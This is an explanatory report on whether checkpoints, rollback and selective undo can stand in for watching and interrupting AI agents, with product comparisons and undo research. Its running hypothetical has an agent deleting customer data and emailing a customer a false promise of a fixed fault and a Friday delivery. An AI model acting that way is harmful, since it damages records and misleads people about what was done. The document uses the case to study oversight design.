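# Checkpoints, Undo and Rollback as Substitutes for Interrupting AI Agents

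## What would it mean for undo to replace interruption?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It edits files, runs commands, changes databases and sends messages, often for many minutes at a time. The person who gave it the task can watch it work and stop it when it goes wrong, or let it finish, check the result, and put everything back as it was if the result is bad. Many agent products now save earlier states of a user's work, so putting things back takes only a few keystrokes. If undoing the agent's work is that easy, watching it may be a waste of time.

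### Agents, harnesses and turns

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions. The model itself only produces text, some of which is a request to open a file or run a command. The software around the model, known as the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next request. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) names four elements that such software must have: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to manage what enters the model's limited input; and control mechanisms such as limits and checks.

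*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness, and makes the harness responsible for tracking state and scheduling recovery. "State" here means the contents of something at a given moment, such as a folder of files or a table of customers. Because recovery depends largely on the harness, two products that run the same model can give their users very different chances of getting this morning's files back.

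A tool call is a single action that the model requests and the harness carries out. A turn is everything the agent does from when the user sends a message until it finishes, stops to ask a question, or is interrupted by the user. A turn may contain one tool call or hundreds.

### Ways of going back

A checkpoint is a saved copy of some state at one moment. It may cover a project's files, the conversation with the agent, a database or a whole machine, but a checkpoint of the files doesn't include the database. Rollback restores the state saved in a checkpoint. Harnesses also use checkpoints to resume a run after a crash. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, counts that as a separate mechanism, which is reasonable because resuming continues the agent's work, while rollback discards some of it.

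Rewind means rolling back the conversation, with or without the files. The conversation is the model's working record of the user's requests, the tool calls and their results. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's situation into an epistemic state (its context and accumulated information) and a world state (the changes it has made to its surroundings). A harness can always roll back the epistemic state by truncating the conversation, but how much of the world state it can roll back depends on which actions the agent took. Anthropic's *File checkpointing* describes the opposite case, in which a function restores files but leaves the conversation intact. The agent's next turn then starts from a record of edits that are no longer on the disk.

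Undo reverses specific actions and can leave everything else unchanged. If an agent makes ten edits and only the fourth is bad, undo can remove just that edit, while rolling back to a checkpoint taken just before the fourth edit also removes the six good edits that followed.

Compensation offsets an action that nobody can erase by taking a new one, such as refunding a charge or correcting a message. The original event stays in the record and in people's memories. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) distinguishes compensation from restoration, which brings back the prior state. Compensation leads to a somewhat different state that the person responsible accepts as good enough, at a cost known in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that compensation can also fail, because it is itself an action in the world.

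Compensation is mostly needed for external effects, which are changes outside the state that a checkpoint covers. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, observes that payments, messages and records in other systems often have "no literal undo", because the agent does not own them. Whether an effect is external depends on the checkpoint. For example, a database change is external to a checkpoint of files, but a database administrator with a recent backup may easily reverse it. An action is irreversible only if neither rollback nor compensation can remove its consequences.

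### One session, overseen at three moments

To illustrate the differences, suppose Ines maintains the ordering system of a small furniture shop. She asks an agent to tidy the project's folders, merge two phone-number columns in the customer table, and write to a customer whose order failed. The agent does all three in one turn, which takes twelve minutes and about sixty tool calls. For the first seven minutes, it moves files into new folders and updates the references between them. In the eighth minute, it copies the work numbers over the home numbers and deletes the work-number column. In the eleventh, it emails the customer to say that the fault is fixed and a replacement chair will arrive on Friday.

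Ines dislikes all of it. The new folders are harder to navigate than the old ones, customers who gave two numbers now have only one on record, and no chair will arrive on Friday.

Papers differ slightly in how they divide up a person's opportunities for oversight. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes approval before execution, review after it, and triggers that halt the agent when a risk signal appears. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) separates retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which draws on interviews with software developers, adds work done before the agent starts, such as setting its limits and planning the task with it. Once a run is under way, a person can do something about a particular action before it happens, during the run, or after the turn is over.

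Approval is permission for a single action, given before it runs. With approvals switched on, Ines would read the email before it was sent and delete the sentence about Friday. She would also see the database command, but she would recognize the danger only if she remembered that some customers have two numbers. Approval would hardly help with the folders, because each move is harmless and only the resulting layout is bad. A person who instead sees and approves only a plan at the start cannot catch an error in the details of one call, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes. Approving each action also becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of them, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

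Interruption means stopping the agent before it has finished its turn. If Ines is watching and stops it in the third minute, she loses three minutes of work, and the table and the email stay as they were. If she stops it in the ninth, she prevents the email, but the phone numbers have already gone. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) points out that stopping the next step does not undo the last one. Stopping can also create new problems, such as files in new folders with references that still point to the old ones. Interruption can prevent whatever has not yet happened and let Ines redirect the agent before it spends more effort on the wrong plan, but only if she is watching at the right time.

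After-the-fact review means judging the work once the turn or task is over. Ines goes for coffee and comes back to a finished project. She can now assess the folder layout as a whole, which she couldn't have done through approvals or a glimpse of minute three. She can also query the table and find the missing numbers, if she thinks to look. She learns about the email too, but only well after it reached the customer's inbox.

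Suppose the harness saved a checkpoint of the project's files before the turn began, and Ines rolls back to it.

| What the agent changed | State after rollback of the files | What could deal with the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside files | Earlier contents are back | Nothing more needed |
| Location of files | Old folders are back, if the checkpoint covers moved files | A separate copy of the whole project |
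| Conversation | Still describes the new layout | Rewind |
| Customer table | Still has one phone column; overwritten numbers still missing | A database backup from before the change |
| Email to the customer | Still in the inbox | A second email, as compensation |

The caveat about moved files matters because a harness may save only the files it changes through its own editing tool and miss whatever a typed command moves or deletes. Anthropic documents this gap for its own coding agent. The remaining rows contain a less obvious problem. The restored code expects two phone columns, but the table now has one, so the ordering system may fail even though it worked both before and after the agent's turn. Wang and colleagues require any recovery to leave all the running components consistent with one another, which a rollback limited to files cannot guarantee.

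### The claim and its five conditions

If an agent's actions are easy to reverse, the argument goes, nobody needs to watch it run. Users can let it finish, judge the work, and roll back what is bad. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this approach, which it called "post-facto validation". It argued that because code is hard to read, people can in many cases check an action's outcome far more easily than the proposed action, and that an undo feature makes it tolerable to run the action first. Anthropic offered users a similar assurance when it announced Claude Code's checkpoint feature in *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously*, saying they could take on more ambitious tasks "knowing you can always return to a prior code state".

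Both versions have limits. Anthropic's assurance is about code. Patil and colleagues, early proponents of undo, concede that nobody can unsend an email after some time has passed. For such actions they fall back on limiting what the agent may do, which they call damage confinement. For instance, they might let an agent read mail but not send it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take the opposing view in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, so somebody has to assess what an agent is doing while it runs. If they are right, even good rollback won't help with the errors that review after the turn misses. But they also write that keeping up with a running agent is often more than people can manage, which is a reason to doubt watching too. A fair test would therefore measure whether people who never interrupt,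 and only review and restore, end up worse off than people who watch with the ordinary, distracted attention they can really give to a run.

For the answer to be no, five conditions have to hold.

1. The harness, or some other system, saved the earlier state. Without a saved copy there may be nothing to return to, because a change can destroy the very information needed to reverse it; *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of a deleted database, which nothing can reconstruct after the command has run.

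2. The saved copy survives and the person can restore it. A copy that the agent has deleted, or that only an absent administrator can write back, is no use at the moment of need, and Waghmare and Sufi accordingly treat authority to restore as a separate requirement from having a record.

3. Restoring leaves no outside effect behind and destroys no later work. Otherwise the person keeps part of the damage or swaps it for new damage: reverting a local file does not retract a software release, in the example of *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), and putting back an old copy of a file can erase what a colleague has since written in it.

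4. Somebody notices the error while restoring is still possible. An unnoticed error prompts no rollback, and with time it can spread into the saved copies as well, as in a case that Yan recounts, where a corrupted file had reached the backups before its owner noticed and restoring from backup brought the corruption back.

5. Reviewing, restoring and redoing the work cost less than watching. If they cost more, reversal may work perfectly and still be the worse bargain, since the time and computation spent on a discarded run are, in the terms of *Revisable by Design*, sunk costs.

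The condition about lost time is the easiest to overlook, because the rollback itself can take a second. Ines loses at most twelve minutes of the agent's time. If the run had lasted ten hours and gone wrong in the first five minutes, stopping it early would have saved nearly ten hours that a rollback at the end could not recover.

The conditions apply to individual actions, not to whole sessions or products. Ines's code edits plausibly meet all five. The table change meets them only if someone backed up the database beforehand and Ines can restore the lost numbers without discarding orders that have come in since. The email fails the third condition once it is sent.

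One such failure in sixty tool calls does not mean Ines has to watch for twelve minutes. Requiring approval for the email alone would have been enough. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly recommends requiring more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. The agent has to ask before it acts, though. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a request that comes after an irreversible action "notification rather than control". Undo could therefore replace interruption for most of a session, with approval still required for a few actions, provided the harness can identify those actions in advance.

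## How do agent products save and restore their work?

Depending on the agent product, a "checkpoint" can save anything from the few files the agent edits to an entire machine and its running programs.

The table shows what each design captures. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, such as one to delete a file or run a script.

| Design | Files that editing tools change | Files that shell commands change | Running programs | Database on another machine |
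|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of edited files (Claude Code) | Yes | Usually not | No | No |
| Hidden git repository (OpenDev, Gemini CLI, Cline) | Yes | Yes, inside the project, unless git ignores them | No | No |
| Ordinary git commits (Aider) | Yes | Only versions already in a commit | No | No |
| Sandbox snapshot (E2B, DeltaBox, Crab) | Yes | Yes, within the part of the disk it covers | Yes | No |
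| Database branch or snapshot | No | No | No | Yes |

### Copies of edited files

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, copies a file just before one of its editing tools changes it. Each user prompt creates a checkpoint, and restoring it returns the copied files to their contents at that prompt. There are no checkpoints within a turn, so restoring to undo a bad edit also discards any good edits made earlier in that turn.

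Anthropic explains that Claude Code stores the copies in a folder called .claude in the user's home directory, next to the conversation transcripts. It keeps copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints of a session. It deletes a session's copies about 30 days after the session last saved one, unless the user sets a longer period. Until then, a user can close the program, resume the session and still rewind, but afterward a rewind may restore nothing.

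To go back, the user types a rewind command or presses Escape twice, then picks an earlier prompt in the session from a list. "Restore code and conversation" returns both to that point. "Restore code" reverts the files and keeps the conversation, which suits a user who wants the agent to keep its record of what it tried. "Restore conversation" reverts the conversation and keeps the files, which suits a user who likes the code but wants to take the discussion in a different direction. After either of the last two, the files and the conversation reflect different points in the session. Two other options summarize part of the conversation without changing any files.

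When Claude Code restores code, it deletes the files its editing tools have created since the checkpoint and writes back the old contents of the files they modified. The menu offers options to restore code only if there are such changes to revert.

The largest gap is still shell commands, which bypass the editing tools. But if an editing tool has already changed a file in the main conversation, Claude Code has a backup of it, and Anthropic notes that a rewind can also reverse what a command did to that file. Claude Code normally doesn't track a person's own edits either, but if they are in a file the agent has also edited, a rewind can remove them along with the agent's.

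If checkpoints save only the changes made with editing tools, how much they miss depends on the work. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and found that shell commands made up 60.4% of tool calls. Many of those commands only read files, but an agent doing this kind of work can easily change files without calling an editing tool. An agent that mostly rewrites source code will leave fewer changes unsaved.

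Anthropic documents two other gaps. A rewind doesn't undo most edits made by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task, even though they use the same editing tools. The exception is a packaged skill that runs in the foreground during the user's own turn. Claude Code also doesn't rewind files that are symbolic links (pointers to files stored elsewhere) or hard links (second names for the same file). Older versions wrote and deleted through such links, so a rewind could alter a file outside the project. Current versions leave these files unchanged during a rewind and warn the user. Anthropic advises using git for permanent history.

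### A hidden git repository

Git is a program that records successive versions of a project. The working tree is the current set of project files on disk. A commit records the files at one moment, with an author, a message and a link to the previous commit. Git uses content-addressed storage, which means it stores each file's contents under a hash, a code computed from those contents. Identical contents have the same hash, so git stores them only once. If an agent changes one file in a project of a thousand, the next snapshot adds one new file and a few short lists of names and hashes. That makes it practical to save the whole folder many times an hour.

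Several harnesses keep the agent's snapshots in a second repository, separate from the user's own, so that they don't clutter the project's history. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) explains why OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, needed one. OpenDev keeps a log of 50 file operations, each with the file's previous contents, and its undo command removes the latest operation from the log and reverses it. But the log records only what the agent's file tools did. If the agent runs a command to install a package and the installer rewrites a configuration file, the log has no entry for that change.

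OpenDev therefore also takes a snapshot at every step that modifies files. It adds the contents of the project folder to the hidden repository and saves a single hash for the whole folder in the session's records. To undo, it compares the current folder with the saved one and restores the files that differ. A scheduled cleanup removes old data after seven days. Git's cleanup keeps anything that a commit or branch refers to, but these snapshots are folder listings without a commit, so users probably can't rely on one more than a week old.

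OpenDev's snapshots can't reverse every filesystem change, although Bui writes that they "make all filesystem changes reversible". OpenDev copies the user's list of files for git to ignore, to keep build by-products out of its hidden repository. Developers commonly put local settings and passwords on the same list, so the snapshots leave those out too.

The products that use hidden repositories differ mainly in when they save. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, saves before running a tool that writes files. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, it commits all the project's files to a repository in the user's home directory, and saves the conversation and the pending tool call in a separate file. A restore brings back all three, so the user sees the agent's request again and can run, change or ignore it. The feature is off until the user edits a settings file.

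Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, saves a checkpoint by default after each tool use, including shell commands. It can restore the files, the conversation or both. Cline's *Checkpoints* recommends approving edits and commands automatically, reviewing the final result and restoring if something is wrong, because "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". That is plausible for mistakes in project files, but automatically approved commands can also change things outside the project folder.

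*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve systems for saving agent state and found that Cline sets no default limit on how long it keeps snapshots. Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, keeps at most 20 snapshots per project, caps the shared store at 500 MB and leaves out files larger than 10 MB. It takes a snapshot before running an editing tool or a shell command that it recognizes as destructive, but no more than once per folder in each turn.

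Destructive commands are hard to recognize. Wu, Chang and colleagues point out that a command that runs a Python script looks the same whether the script deletes a folder or only prints a number. To be safe, Hermes would have to save before every unfamiliar command, but storage is already a concern. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that checkpoints are now off by default because they take up considerable space over time and most users never roll back. Leaving checkpoints off is sensible, but new users of Hermes or Gemini CLI who haven't changed the settings have nothing to restore after their first bad run.

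OpenCode, another coding agent, can restore files only if the project is already a git repository. Even then, it restores only the files that it attributes to the agent's own steps, and it does not restore untracked files larger than 2 MiB or anything outside the active directory. IBM warns users of its coding assistant that a restore overwrites any unsaved changes in the workspace, presumably including any the user is still typing.

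### Commits in the user's own repository

Aider, an older command-line coding agent, commits its changes directly to the project's ordinary git history. Aider's *Git integration* describes how the agent first commits any uncommitted changes in a file it is about to edit, then makes its own edit and commits that separately, adding "(aider)" to the author's name. A smaller language model writes the commit message. The undo command discards the last change, and the user can undo older ones with git's own commands.

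Aider's preliminary commit keeps the user's unfinished changes separate from the agent's edits, so undoing an edit doesn't remove them. These commits also stay in the history until someone deliberately removes them, whereas most hidden snapshots expire or get deleted. However, the history fills with small automatic commits, which colleagues will see if the user shares the repository. And since Aider commits its own edits, a file that a shell command creates and then damages may never have been committed.

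### Snapshots of a whole sandbox

Programs keep part of their state in memory, which none of the designs described so far saves. If an agent changes the settings of a running web server, restoring every file on the disk won't change the server back. The software that runs a sandbox can save the sandbox's files and running programs together. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running an agent's commands, either a container (a walled-off part of an operating system) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer).

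E2B rents out such sandboxes. According to Wu, Li and colleagues, when a developer's program requests a snapshot, E2B briefly pauses the sandbox while it saves the disk and memory. The snapshot lasts until someone deletes it. To restore the work, E2B starts a new sandbox from the snapshot, and it can start several from the same one.

Saving a whole machine this way took an average of 1.07 seconds, and restoring it took 0.42 seconds, when Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) ran E2B on their own server for *DeltaBox*. That delay would hardly matter to a person who rolls back once a day, but it adds up for the agents DeltaBox is meant for, which try many approaches to one problem and back out of the failures, sometimes dozens of times in a task. The researchers also found that only about 12% of a program's memory and 0.005% of the file data changed on average between one step and the next, so most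 of the copying was unnecessary.

DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. It keeps files in layers, with one writable layer on top of several read-only ones. To save, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it for later changes. To restore, it switches back to the earlier stack of layers. For memory, it makes a frozen duplicate of the running program. This is quick because the duplicate and the original share memory until one of them changes it. To restore, it starts a new duplicate from the frozen one. DeltaBox also writes a copy to disk in the background, in case it has to discard the frozen duplicate to free memory.

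In tests on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, a checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds on average and ran entirely while the agent was waiting for the model's next response. A restore took 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 milliseconds when it used the copy on disk. Restoring by copying back the project folder and repeating all the earlier commands took 14.2 seconds.

DeltaBox, however, saves only the agent's processes and the folder with the task's code, not files elsewhere in the sandbox. *Planarian* (2026), a similar system, snapshots the container's entire root file system, so it should also reverse changes to the operating system's settings.

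Crab instead saves time by skipping a checkpoint when no files or running programs have changed. It checks for changes after each exchange with the model by monitoring the requests that programs make to the operating system. With Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, it skipped 87% of checkpoints. Wu, Chang and colleagues compared its decisions with manual labels for 2,063 exchanges from another agent and found that it had missed no change that needed saving. Half of its checkpoints took about 0.1 seconds or less, and 99% took about 1 second or less. Saving memory accounted for almost all of the delay in the slow ones.

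In the same paper, Wu, Chang and colleagues tested what happens when the saved copy is incomplete. They replayed recorded runs of tasks that the agents could solve, crashed each sandbox once at a random point, and continued from what had been saved.

| What the system restored | Terminal-Bench, Claude Code | Terminal-Bench, iFlow | SWE-bench, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% correct | 8% | 9% |
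| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Files and programs as needed (Crab) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring files was enough for fixing bugs, where only the final code counts, but it failed in most of the command-line tasks, which often depend on programs running in the background. These results are for resuming a run after a crash. Discarding a bad result is easier, because a person who rolls back can restart a missing server by hand before asking the agent to try again, as long as they know the server was part of the earlier state.

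Some frameworks for building agents offer something close to conversation-only recovery. LangGraph, for instance, saves the messages, intermediate results and pending steps at each stage of a workflow. Wu, Li and colleagues note that going back to an earlier stage runs the later tool calls again. Going back does not restore the files those calls changed the first time.

### One edit and one deletion

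Suppose Ines asks her agent to raise the shop's delivery fee. The agent changes the fee in `delivery.py` with its editing tool, then decides `old_rates.csv` is no longer needed and deletes it with a shell command. A test copy of the shop's website, running in the same sandbox, has already loaded the new fee. Ines wants everything back as it was. Each design has a snapshot from just before the edit, and the agent never edited `old_rates.csv` earlier in the session.

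| | Copies of edited files | Hidden git repository | Sandbox snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delivery.py` | Old fee is back | Old fee is back | Old fee is back |
| `old_rates.csv` | Still missing | Back, unless git ignores it | Back |
| Test website | Still uses the new fee | Still uses the new fee | Uses the old fee |

If the product saves copies of edited files, Ines could easily believe that the restore had worked, because the file she was thinking about is correct. The hidden repository does better because its snapshot covered the whole folder, including a file the agent hadn't yet touched. But Google's examples of what triggers a checkpoint in Gemini CLI are tools that write files, so if the agent had deleted `old_rates.csv` before making its edit, the turn's only snapshot might have come after the deletion.

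Under the first two designs, the test website needs a restart after a rollback. Until then, it runs on code that is no longer on the disk, and Ines may think the rollback failed when it restored the files but not the running program. The sandbox snapshot avoids this by restoring the website's memory along with its files.

### Database branches and snapshots

Ines's customer table is on a hosting company's server, so none of these restores would affect it. Dong and colleagues write that DeltaBox can keep a network connection alive through a rollback but undoes nothing at the other end. Reversing a write to a remote database requires the cooperation of the service that runs it. If the database runs inside the sandbox, a snapshot of the full disk and memory includes it.

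Database operators can save state by taking a snapshot, which holds the whole database at one moment. Many systems also log every change, so an operator can restore the database to a chosen time by loading an earlier snapshot and replaying the log up to that point. How far back the operator can go depends on how long they keep the snapshots and the log.

Some services also offer branches. A branch is a second database that starts with the same contents as the original, and people or agents can change it separately. To avoid copying everything, the two databases usually share each piece of stored data until it changes in one of them, much as DeltaBox's duplicates share memory.

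With a branch, Ines can inspect the result before it reaches her customers. She creates the branch before the agent starts, gives the agent access only to the branch, and checks the merged phone column when the agent is done. If numbers are missing, she deletes the branch, and the real table is unchanged. If she had only a snapshot, she would find the damage in the live table, and restoring the snapshot would erase the orders placed since it was taken.

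A branch goes out of date because customers keep placing orders in the original while the agent works. Ines therefore can't simply replace the original with the branch when she is satisfied. She has to run the same change again on the real table, which by then may contain a customer with two numbers who wasn't there when she made the branch.

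## How can one change be undone without losing the work that followed it?

Restoring an old copy of a file, like restoring a snapshot of Ines's customer table, can erase work people have done since. Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied this problem since at least the 1980s, mostly in text editors and drawing programs. Their methods differ in how much later work they preserve and how they handle work that depends on the mistake.

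Ines's agent makes three edits to `delivery.py`:

- Edit A inserts `RUSH_FEE = 30` as line 12.
- Edit B inserts a comment at the top of the file, which pushes the fee down to line 13.
- Edit C changes the fee from 30 to 35.

Ines then decides that the shop won't offer rush delivery, so she wants to undo A and keep the comment. B is unrelated to A, but C depends on A, because without A there is no fee to change.

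### Undoing in reverse order

Most programs offer linear undo, which reverses operations one at a time, starting with the latest. Mancini, Dix and Levialdi's *Reflections on Undo* explains it with a model that Archer, Conway and Schneider proposed in 1984. The "active script" lists the commands that produced the current document, and the "pending script" lists those that the user has undone and can still redo. Undo moves the last command from the active script to the pending one, and redo moves it back.

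To undo A this way, Ines has to undo C and B first, so she loses the comment along with the fee. Redo doesn't help, because it would bring back A first. If she types anything new at this point, a typical program also discards the undone commands, as *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications* (Myers, Lai and colleagues, 2015) describes, so she can no longer return to the version she started from. Rolling the file back to a checkpoint from before A removes the same three edits in one step.

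*US&R* (Vitter, 1984), a recovery package whose name stands for "undo, skip and redo", would let Ines keep the comment. It stores the history as a tree, so new work after an undo starts a new branch and the old version stays available on the old one. Ines would undo all three edits, skip A and redo B. She would also skip C, because it no longer has a fee to change. If a skip or redo could mean more than one thing, the package lists the possibilities for her to choose from.

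She gets the file she wanted, but it takes several steps. Prakash and Knister (1994), in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, point out that colleagues who have the same document open may see their own work vanish and come back for no apparent reason.

Programs also differ in what happens when the user undoes an undo. The text editor Emacs records each undo as a new operation at the end of the history, so the user can reverse it later and get back to any previous state. Other programs switch back and forth between two states, or don't let the user undo an undo. Mancini and colleagues show that no realistic program can have an undo command that always reverses whatever came before it, including another undo. Suppose a user could apply either of two commands, *a* or *b*, to the same document. Undo brings back the original document in both cases. A second undo would then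 have to produce the result of *a* and, by the same reasoning, the result of *b*, so the two results would have to be identical.

Each program therefore needs its own rule, which users have to learn. Mancini and colleagues cite experiments in which experienced Microsoft Word users had great difficulty predicting what undo would do in some situations. The same uncertainty matters to someone who has just restored the wrong checkpoint, because they can return to the state they left only if the product saved it.

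### Reversing one earlier change

Selective undo reverses a chosen operation and leaves the later ones in place. Berlage (1994), in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*, proposed a version for graphical programs that runs the inverse of the chosen command as a new command at the end of the history. Every operation therefore needs an inverse. For example, the inverse of deleting a line is inserting it again, which works only if the history recorded what the line contained.

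However, the stored inverse may no longer fit the document. Edit A inserted line 12, so its inverse is "delete line 12". Since B pushed everything down, line 12 now holds unrelated code, and the fee is on line 13.

Prakash and Knister handle this with three functions, which the designer of each application has to supply:

- Inverse(A) gives the operation that cancels A.
- Conflict(A, B) is true if A and the operation after it, B, cannot swap places.
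- Transpose(A, B) rewrites two operations that don't conflict in the opposite order, as B′ followed by A′, with the same final result.

B′ has to be the edit that would have taken place if A had never happened. Write S for the document before the edits, and read each line from left to right as a sequence of operations. Then:

S · A · B · Inverse(A′) = S · B′ · A′ · Inverse(A′) = S · B′

The left side shows what the program does: it adds one new operation to the existing history. The right side shows the document as it would have been without A. In the example, A′ is "insert the fee at line 13", so its inverse correctly deletes line 13.

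When more edits follow A, the program moves A past them one at a time until A reaches the end of the history or conflicts with an edit. In Ines's file, A moves past B but conflicts with C, so the program doesn't undo A and reports C as the reason. If she undoes C first, the program can cancel C against its inverse, move A to the end and reverse it. The comment stays in the file throughout. The program doesn't need the operations before A, so it can discard old history and still undo any operation it has kept.

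A program may refuse to undo a change that conflicts with a later one, because running the inverse anyway can give the wrong result. Prakash and Knister give the example of a circle of radius 6. One user doubles the radius to 12, and then another sets it to 4. If the program ignores the conflict and undoes the doubling, it halves the radius to 2, a size the circle never had. If it then undoes the second change, it restores the radius of 12 recorded before that change. Undoing the two changes in the opposite order gives 6. With a proper conflict check, the order in which a user undoes several changes doesn't affect the result.

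Regional undo is a simpler alternative. The user selects part of a document, and the program reverses the most recent operation there. Ines would select the fee line and press undo twice, reversing C and then A. The comment would stay because it lies outside the selection. Emacs has long offered this for text, and Myers and colleagues describe a version for selected spreadsheet cells. They consider regional undo easier to build than general selective undo, because always reversing the latest operation in the region makes conflicts less likely. It becomes ambiguous when an operation lies only partly inside the selection, such as when an agent has replaced ten lines and the user selects four of them. One proposal is to undo only the part that overlaps.

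Programmers can also find an edit by looking through the history. Yoon and Myers (2015), in *Supporting Selective Undo in a Code Editor*, brought selective undo to programming with a tool called Azurite. *Visualization of fine-grained code change history* describes Azurite's timeline of past edits and a view that shows how any fragment of code looked at earlier moments. Azurite undoes selected edits by adding their inverses to the end of the history, and it gives the user several ways to resolve conflicts. A similar tool would suit someone who comes back to sixty tool calls from an agent and objects to one of them.

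### What counts as a dependency?

All this depends on a good Conflict function. Prakash and Knister had trouble writing one for DistEdit, their toolkit for shared text editors. At first, two edits conflicted if they touched the same or neighboring characters, and undo often failed when users expected it to work. If Ann deleted a word letter by letter and Bob typed something right after the gap, Ann could not recover any of the word, because her last deletion conflicted with Bob's typing and each of her other deletions conflicted with the next. When the researchers removed the rule about neighboring characters, undo worked in such cases but sometimes scrambled the text. A user who deleted "b" and "c" from "abcd" and then undid both deletions could get "acbd". The researchers solved this by recording a unique point of insertion or deletion for each edit, as well as its numerical position.

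Comparing the positions of edits cannot reveal every dependency in code. Suppose that, instead of changing the fee, C had added a line forty lines further down that charges `RUSH_FEE` at checkout. A text editor would find no conflict between edits so far apart and would remove A. The checkout would then fail because it refers to a fee that no longer exists. Prakash and Knister let the application's designer decide what counts as a conflict, and a designer who knows the programming language could catch this case. But one part of a program may also depend on another through a file format or a database column, so it would be wise to run the project's tests after any selective undo.

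Sometimes the user's wishes are also unclear. Myers and colleagues interviewed nine Photoshop users about a drawing in which somebody makes a star and then duplicates it. All nine said the copies should remain if that person undoes the creation of the first star. The researchers then added a step in which the person recolors the star before copying it. All but one said that undoing the recoloring should change the color of the copies too.

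The first answer fits the inverse model, in which the program reverses only the chosen operation in the current state. The second fits the script model, in which the program removes the operation from the history and runs all the later ones again. A programmer might well have the same mixed preferences. For example, if an agent writes a faulty function and copies it into three files, undoing the fault in the original should probably fix the copies too.

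Agents also tend to make many changes in one action, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears. When only some of the changes in a group conflict with later work, DistEdit reverses the rest, on the assumption that users prefer a partial undo to none. That is reasonable for prose but seems a poor default for code, because a program with only some references changed back to the old name will probably not run.

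### Whose change should undo reverse?

Dix (1995), in *Moving Between Contexts*, illustrates the basic problem with two users. Alison changes a shared document, Brian makes another change, and Alison presses undo. Global undo reverses Brian's change, because it was the last. Local undo reverses Alison's, which Dix believes is what users want in all but the most tightly coordinated editors. In earlier work with Gregory Abowd, Dix had found that local undo has a clear meaning if the two changes would give the same result in either order. The program can then treat Brian's change as the first and reverse Alison's as the most recent. Moving A past B is a way to make this work for text, where an earlier insertion shifts everything after it.

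People who work alone also face this problem when they use an agent. If Ines corrects a price while the agent is editing the same file, restoring a checkpoint may remove her correction too. DistEdit records who made each operation and when. A harness that recorded the same information could let her reverse everything the agent did after ten o'clock while keeping her own edits, except where the two conflict.

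DistEdit offered both kinds of undo, and Prakash and Knister found that global undo often confused users, who could not predict what it would reverse because the last change might be in a part of the document they weren't looking at. Global undo was useful when a whole group wanted to return to a known earlier state and discard all recent changes, whoever had made them. Rolling back to a checkpoint is helpful in the same situation.

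Other settings may call for a different rule. In Seifried and Rendl's preliminary study of undo on large shared whiteboards, users expected regional undo rather than global or personal undo. The researchers then tested three versions, and users most preferred the one based on their field of view.

Yu (2016) wrote in *Introducing Selective Undo Features in a Collaborative Editor* that collaborative editing still had no practical support for selective undo after nearly three decades of research, and presented an implementation for Emacs. Better algorithms can't remove every difficulty. Dix writes in *Undo and History*, an overview of this research, that formal analysis of undo with several users confirmed that "some nasty cases will always remain".

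Abowd and Dix (1992) concluded in *Giving undo attention* that designers should treat undo as a user's intention to support, not as a command to implement. A user can often carry out that intention without an undo button. Ines could delete the fee line by hand, or tell the agent to remove rush delivery and keep the comment. The agent might also find the line at checkout that uses the fee, which an ordinary undo command would miss. But its repair is a new set of edits that may contain mistakes, so she would have to check those edits too.

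### Tests on files, git and databases

Waghmare and Sufi tested several recovery methods on the kinds of changes agents make. In the file experiment, they made an edit on the agent's behalf, in some cases made a later edit on behalf of someone else, and then tried to undo the first one. They compared restoring the whole file from a copy saved before the agent's edit, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since that edit, and using a three-way merge.

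A three-way merge can undo an agent's edit while keeping later work. It normally compares two versions of a text with a common ancestor. To undo an edit, the program can use the file just after the agent's edit as the common ancestor and merge the copy saved before the edit with the current file. Where only one of these two versions differs from the ancestor, the merge uses the text from that version. This restores the old wording where the agent changed it and keeps later changes made elsewhere. If both versions differ from the ancestor in the same place, a person has to decide.

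| Later edit by someone else | Whole-file restore | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original file back (4 of 4) | Original file back (4 of 4) | Original file back (4 of 4) |
| In a separate paragraph | Later work erased (4 of 4) | Deferred (4 of 4) | Agent's edit removed, later work kept (4 of 4) |
| On the same line | Later work erased (4 of 4) | Deferred (4 of 4) | Deferred (4 of 4) |

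"Deferred" means the method left the file unchanged, with the agent's mistake still in it. This protects the later work, but someone still has to reconcile the two edits.

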